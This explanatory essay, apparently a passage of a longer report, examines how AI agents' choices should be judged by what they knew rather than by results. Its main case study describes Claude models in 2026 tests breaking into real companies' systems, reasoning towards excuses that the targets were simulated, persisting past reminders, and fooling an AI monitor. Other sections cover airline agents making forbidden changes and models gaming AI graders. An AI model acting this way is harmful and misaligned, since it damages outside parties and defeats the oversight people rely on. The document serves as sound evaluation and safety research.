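Models given the irrelevant note also knew about the failure, but they rarely switched to the worse tool. Models that read the same lesson after a success chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The switch happened when a model had both a recent failure and a note about failures.

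Some of this may have been reasonable. In half the situations, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. With that statement, the lessons raised the share choosing the worse tool by only about 4 percentage points, compared with about 18 without it. Without the statement, the failure might be a reason to suspect that the better tool had just broken. But the lesson added no evidence of this, because the model that wrote it was given only the log and the failure.

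Some of the lessons were sensible advice for a different situation. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. In the next session, the agent applied this to a new run and started with the worse tool. Grok 4.7 wrote that a tool's historical success rate is only a weak tie-break, which is close to advising the agent to ignore expected value. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote that a failure in roughly one run in eight was to be expected, and advised keeping the better tool.

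Good luck did much less harm. When the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference, because under them the writer must work out why a failed attempt failed and how to prevent it. A writer who follows them has to find a fault even if there wasn't one. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but not for choosing the worse one.

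The warning in the table was an instruction to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand, and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound. It helped some models a lot, but not Mistral Large 4. The neutral instruction was the same after success and failure, and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change. It reduced the average more than the warning did, though nobody can tell which of its two features was responsible.

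Nakayashiki tested these remedies only with failures that didn't indicate a broken tool. An agent that had learned to change nothing after one failure might keep using a tool that really had broken. It would be better to log each failure and let the agent recalculate each tool's success rate, because a broken tool's recent record would soon get worse.

The average harm in a single run was small. If the better tool succeeds 84% of the time and the worse one 60%, an agent that switches after 11.6% of failures lowers its overall success rate by less than half a percentage point. But the experiment tested only one note read once, while real agents store many notes and reread them. It also didn't test agents without a log, which would have less reason to doubt a bad lesson.

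### Judging choices by their consistency

Nakayashiki could score each choice without running either tool, because the log showed which was better. Testers often have no such record. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, discusses an agent that decides which insurance claims to forward. Experts might disagree about the right choices, and scoring by results would partly measure luck. Helzner therefore asks whether the agent's choices are consistent with maximizing expected utility, given beliefs and values estimated from those choices.

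The measure is a number called α, which describes how strongly an agent's choices depend on expected utility:

P(choosing option i) = exp(α × EU(i)) ÷ Σ exp(α × EU(j))

EU(i) is the option's expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum covers all the options. When α is 0, the agent chooses at random. As α grows, the agent becomes increasingly certain to choose the option with the highest expected utility. If two options have expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.5, an agent with an α of 10 chooses the better one 88% of the time, and an agent with an α of 30 chooses it 99.8% of the time.

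This gives partial credit to an agent that usually chooses well but makes mistakes when the options are close, which a verdict of "rational" or "irrational" would not. Helzner tested it on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models by July 2026. Each model handled insurance claims and bets on urns like Ellsberg's at different temperatures, which control how random its output is. Helzner found evidence that temperature affected α in two of the four combinations of model and task. In the other two, the evidence was too weak to conclude that it did.

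Consistency is a flawed standard because an agent can be consistently wrong. George, who mortgaged his house because he was sure he would win the lottery, chose the option with the highest expected utility given his beliefs, so he could have a very high α. So could a fraudster who weighs risks and rewards perfectly. Because α is measured relative to the agent's own beliefs, it doesn't show whether those beliefs match the agent's evidence or whether its goals are acceptable.

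A low α is also ambiguous, because the agent might be careless or might be following a different rule, such as Buchak's, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Helzner says the model has the wrong form to detect an aversion to unknown odds, and doesn't use it to rank language models. A few choices also aren't enough to determine an agent's beliefs and values separately. An agent that turns down a risky claim may think a loss is likely, or unlikely but very bad.

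### Checking whether the agent acted too soon

Some mistakes are easier to spot in an agent's actions than in how the task ends. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy forbids it, but the agent cancels anyway and the conversation ends politely. A second language model, used as a judge, reads the transcript and passes the agent.

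Im ran 2,160 such conversations with simulated customers of airlines and shops, using the tau2-bench benchmark. Consistency was again a poor guide to accuracy. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed a conversation twice, but it agreed only 56.2% of the time with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

Two people then independently assessed 120 of the conversations and found 11 in which the agent had changed the database when it shouldn't have changed anything. The judge passed at least ten of the 11, and a stronger model passed six. When Im also gave the stronger model the airline's policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly.

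A simple rule caught all 11 without using a language model. It flags a premature commitment when the agent makes a change to the database that the task didn't call for.

However, the rule requires someone to specify in advance whether a change is appropriate, which is usually what the agent has to decide in a real airline. The rule also doesn't check whether the agent made the right change. If the customer is entitled to cancel one reservation and the agent cancels another, the agent will still pass.

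The simple rule would also miss an agent that broke the rules and got lucky. Suppose the agent cancels a reservation without checking whether the customer is entitled to cancel, and the customer happens to be entitled. Both the benchmark and the simple rule will pass the agent, because the final database is correct and the task did call for a change. This seems to be common. Im cites a study of the airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was right. To catch these calls, a check would have to confirm that the agent looked up the relevant facts before it acted.

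Such checks can also fail if they don't receive the right information. Im added safeguards that examined the evidence before each change, but they didn't significantly reduce the number of forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the summary passed to the safeguards left out facts such as the order's status, so the safeguards blocked legitimate requests.

### Rewarding steps instead of final answers

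Checking for premature changes covers one kind of step. A developer could go further and reward every step in the model's work (process supervision) rather than only the final answer (outcome supervision).

The difference is clearest when bad reasoning gives a right answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so outcome supervision would reward the bad method. It would probably correct the pupil eventually, but only if the exercises included enough fractions on which the trick fails, such as 13/39, where crossing out the threes gives 1/9 instead of 1/3.

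Outcome supervision is also a slow way to learn long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent will succeed in only 36% of attempts. A typical failed attempt contains about 48 sound steps and one or two bad ones. A grader who marks each step can identify the bad ones, but a single reward at the end doesn't show which they were.

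But paying experts to check every step is expensive, and AI graders miss a lot. Im cites a finding by Mohammadi (2026) that when the final answer was right, AI judges found only 45% of the defects in the work that led to it. Such graders would approve much of the bad reasoning behind lucky successes, the cases where process supervision should help most.

A model can also learn to please the grader. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. That is one commentator's impression, but training can create such an incentive. For example, if each approved step earned a point, a model could score higher by splitting five useful steps into twenty trivial ones.

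One way to avoid this is to reward each step by how much it raises the estimated chance of success. If the estimate goes from 50% to 80%, then to 75%, and finally to 100%, the rewards are 30, −5 and 25, which add up to the total rise of 50. Padding gets no reward because it doesn't change the estimate.

If each step is rewarded by how much it changes the estimated chance of success, luck still affects the score. An agent that sensibly tests a program before releasing it may find a serious bug, which lowers the estimated chance of finishing on time. The agent would then get a negative reward for running the test, although the test was a good idea. To judge the step by what was known beforehand, the grader must score it by its expected return before anyone sees the test's result, and compare that with the expected returns of the agent's other options.

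In the tiger problem, after two reports that agree, opening a door has an expected value of 6.7 and listening again has an expected value of 7.8. An agent that opens a door at that point makes a mistake that loses 1.1 in expected value, whether it finds the prize or the tiger. Developers can score every step by expected value in a game whose odds they set. For most real tasks they have only estimates, and a model trained on those estimates will also learn the errors in them.

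A written step may also differ from the reasoning that produced the action. In a few of Nakayashiki's tests, a model chose one tool but gave a reason for choosing the other. If developers reward the explanation, they may improve it without improving the model's choices.

Results are still useful for checking the graders. If, over thousands of comparable tasks, the steps a grader marks as sound lead to success no more often than the steps it marks as unsound, the developer has good reason to distrust the grader.

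## How should an AI agent's harmful act be judged when it misread its situation?

Judging an agent by what it knew requires finding out what it knew. Anthropic had to do this in 2026 after some of its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but they actually did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. The prompt did not specify which systems were off limits.

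There were four incidents. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. It used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target, searched for it and broke into an unrelated company's system. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, downloading user records and deleting an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. A fault in the test software kept the exercise running, and the model eventually broke into an outsider's machine.

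### How the verdict changed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered every incident except the one involving Opus 4.6, which the company hadn't yet found. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is a fault in the model's own tendencies. It said the prompt had misled the models, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for parts of the exercise. Anthropic still criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, and was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

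The July verdict relied on what the models had written in their reasoning. If they believed what they wrote, a standard that judges acts by the agent's beliefs would excuse much of what they did.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still partly blamed the set-up, but added that the models seemed to have reasoned towards the conclusion that let them continue. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, was harsher, finding biased reasoning and recklessness. It also conceded that the company shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

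The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned, because researchers who look closer have mostly found benign explanations. In this case, however, a closer look weakened the initial benign explanation.

The September assessment raises two doubts. A model might have sincerely believed something its evidence didn't support, which in a person would be a kind of negligence. Or it might have known that the target could be real and written the simulation story as an excuse, which would be recklessness in the usual sense. Anthropic uses "recklessness" more loosely, to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

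Even the beliefs that Mythos 5 stated don't fully excuse it. When investigators replayed part of its run and asked for the probability that the target was real, it answered 5%. If completing the exercise is worth 1 and breaking into a real company is worth −1,000, attacking has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about −49. When asked why it was going ahead, the model lowered its estimate to 1% or 2%, but even at 1% the expected value is about −9. For the expected value to be positive, the model would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the target was fake. In the model's defence, its next step was only to register an account, and it said it would stop if it met a genuine-looking identity check.

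### Finding out what a model knew

Investigators can read the reasoning that a model writes between actions. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if the internet was real. It then decided that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. So it had not overlooked the danger. But the text can't prove that the model believed its conclusion, since models don't write down everything that influences them.

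To test whether Mythos 5 could have read its evidence better, Anthropic showed each result the model had received to a fresh copy of it, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1%.

The comparison shows that the model could recognise these signs, but not what it should have concluded overall, because the copies saw each sign in isolation and a good simulation also looks real. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, because the prompt implied it. If each sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, ten independent signs should raise its credence that the internet is real from 1% to 91%. If each is only 1.1 times as likely, they should raise it to about 2.6%. Even that is far too high for the attack to be worthwhile on the scores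 above.

Investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published, it almost never did, although it had seen more evidence. Repeating the question like this is a good way to detect a change of view, but the answers depend on how the investigator asks. When the question came as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%.

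The most informative method was to rerun the model from a chosen point with the evidence altered. Investigators added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. So the belief that nothing was real was not the main cause of its behaviour. But when its results included an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

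Reruns also showed that Mythos 5 was harder to stop once it had continued past a reminder. An explicit reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since.

A rerun can show what a model tends to do, but not what it believed on the original occasion. Each rerun also starts from a transcript in which the model has already misbehaved, which may make further misbehavior more likely. Other AI models graded the reruns and sometimes simulated the replies from outside systems. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

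Finally, investigators used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tools found an internal signal that the environment was real. If the tools were reliable, this would suggest that the model was insincere, but they sometimes produce fabricated output, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

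### The three models compared

Anthropic has not yet examined the Opus 4.6 incident in the same depth as the others.

| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it said about its targets** | They were simulated | They belonged to a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | They were real, but part of the exercise |
| **How it treated contrary evidence** | Explained it away and ran no systematic tests | Ran tests, but misread the results | Accepted that the company was real, but didn't check whether it had permission |
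| **What reliably stopped it in reruns** | A plain statement that the target was real | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | An instruction that access was prohibited |

The research model took the question most seriously, but it interpreted only 31% of its test findings as signs that it was on the real internet. A fresh copy interpreted 66% of the same findings that way. When investigators replayed this part of the run, the model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of the replays. It readily admitted afterwards that its reasoning had been biased.

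The July report praised this model for stopping, but Anthropic had based that encouraging conclusion on one fortunate run. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

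Allowing the model to quit made much more difference. Investigators added an instruction that the model could end the exercise without penalty if a fault made the exercise impossible. They then reran the exercise from the moment the model found its target gone, and it always quit within four turns.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also answered 75% of the time that it had permission to attack. The question of permission came up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. Evidence that the company was a long-established business made no difference, since the model's answers already treated the company as real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut how often the model interacted with the system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was only reading. When investigators asked who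 had given it permission, it answered every time that nobody had. Its mistake resembles that of Brad, the physician's assistant who injected a drug without looking at the label.

Ranked by results, Opus 4.7 would come last, because its attack had the most serious impact, according to the July report. But by September, Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, because it had persisted despite strong contrary evidence and its stated doubts made so little difference to its behaviour.

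### How much of the fault was in the set-up?

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the affair as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. This view has considerable merit, because none of the break-ins would have happened in a properly sealed environment. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the environment, the old wording becomes false and misleads the model, but the new instruction still applies.

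But a shared set-up can't explain why some models behave much worse than others in the same conditions. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that had no solution within its stated limits. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

In all these harmful runs, the model thought that something about the situation was fake, and this time it was right. Being right doesn't make its conduct acceptable, because a model that attacks whenever it thinks nothing is real will eventually be wrong. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because if the exercise contained obvious signs of being artificial, the model may have had better evidence for its belief than Mythos 5 had in the real incident.

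A model may have good reason to expect simulations, since many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated. The company suspects that its models have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. This training can justify a high credence that a situation is simulated, but hardly the near certainty a model would need before doing something that would be dangerous if the situation were real.

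Anthropic also reassessed one of its own decisions. It trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. At the time, the company had weak evidence that these exercises made models lazy and little evidence that they helped. The released version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Later experiments linked a wider set of such exercises to less biased reasoning, and Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake "stemming from imperfect information". The omission might still have been reasonable by the foresight standard, depending on whether Anthropic could have run the later experiments beforehand, and at what expense.

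Anthropic is judging its own models and tests, so an outside check would be valuable. It has agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks such an inquiry should trace how an agent's reasoning developed, ask whether it would have done worse in other circumstances, and look for the causes in its training. On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the September assessment.

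### What developers ask of an agent that lacks context

*Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its general-access models to behave, lists limited knowledge of the context as one of the main reasons an AI model might act unsafely. It doesn't tell models to stop whenever they are unsure, since refusing has downsides too, and it warns against asking more questions than a simple task needs.

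The model should weigh an action's benefits against its possible harms, considering factors such as how probable, severe and reversible the harm is and how many people it would affect. This is close to an expected value calculation. Another factor is how responsible the model would be, for instance if someone had deceived it into causing the harm. Reduced responsibility matters a great deal when assigning blame afterwards, but it is a poor reason to discount a harm when deciding whether to act. An agent that suspects someone has misinformed it should be more careful, because its other estimates may be wrong too.

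The constitution also generally sets a higher standard for what a model does on its own judgment than for what it does on explicit request. In its example, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions. By this standard, Mythos 5 had less excuse for publishing a package to the world than for attacking the fictional company, which was its assigned task. But the distinction isn't sharp, because the exercises left the choice of method open, and a model could regard almost any step towards the goal as part of its instructions.

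A model may be unable to detect its own mistakes, so under the constitution Claude should give priority to human oversight and not undermine people's ability to stop it. This safeguard works only if somebody is watching, and Anthropic didn't discover any of the incidents until July, though each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### Grading a risky act that harms nobody

Investigators who examine only the cases that end in harm will miss agents that took the same risks and were lucky. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by stopping a recorded task at a dangerous point and asking a model to write its next thought and action. The action never takes effect, so its result can't influence the grade.

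In one scenario, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original version and an intensive care monitor in a variation. Other variations change things such as how many people the action affects or whether anyone can reverse it.

A panel of AI judges decides separately whether the model noticed the risk and whether its action was safe. Shang and colleagues found that models that notice a risk tend to act more safely, but not always. A single score would therefore not distinguish a model that never saw the danger from one that described it and went ahead.

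The test also includes pairs of scenarios that differ in whether the agent can do what the user asked without causing the harm, so a model can't earn a good score by refusing everything. Across 20 models and 1,249 test items, unsafe actions were much more common when there was no safe way to comply.

| Share of actions that were unsafe | A safe way to comply exists | No safe way exists |
|---|---|---|
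| **Leading commercial models** | 5–7% | 27–40% |
| **General open-weight models** | 12–22% | 58–83% |

Many models also failed to become more careful when they lost a safeguard. Shang and colleagues took cases that a model had handled safely and removed the chance for someone to review the action before it took effect. In 52.3% of these cases, the model's new response was unsafe.

The judges receive a note explaining the risk in each scenario, but the model doesn't. The grade is therefore fair only if the scenario itself contains enough clues for the model to identify the risk.

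Graders who read an agent's reasoning can also repeat its errors. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitoring systems, itself an AI model, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it read the agent's reasoning and accepted that the environment was simulated. When investigators removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But the reasoning helped in the research model's case, where the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't described the harm. It seems best to grade each transcript with and without the reasoning, and to look closely where the grades differ.

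### How people judge decisions made with AI

Outcome bias persists when a machine makes the decision. In an experiment reported in *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), one participant entrusted a risky investment to another, who could decide alone or use an algorithm. The first participant then rewarded or penalised the second, either before or after learning how the investment had done. Results strongly influenced these evaluations whether the person or the algorithm had made the choice. The people investing didn't seem to adapt to this, as they used the algorithm as often and took as much risk whether they were evaluated before or after the result was known.

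In that experiment, the reward or penalty always went to a person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of how people divide responsibility between a person and an AI system that work together. The 1,801 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants held the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person, even when they had to imagine being that human member.

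Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to participants seeing the AI system as less free to act independently and so expecting more of the person beside it. The studies weren't preregistered and all used imagined bank loans, so the effect could be weaker elsewhere, but it appeared in all four.

The participants' reasoning has some basis, since many employers expect staff to check an AI system's work. But whether a loan officer could have caught a mistake depends on what the system showed the officer. An officer who received only a list of approvals and rejections was much less likely to notice discrimination than one who could read the reasons for each decision.
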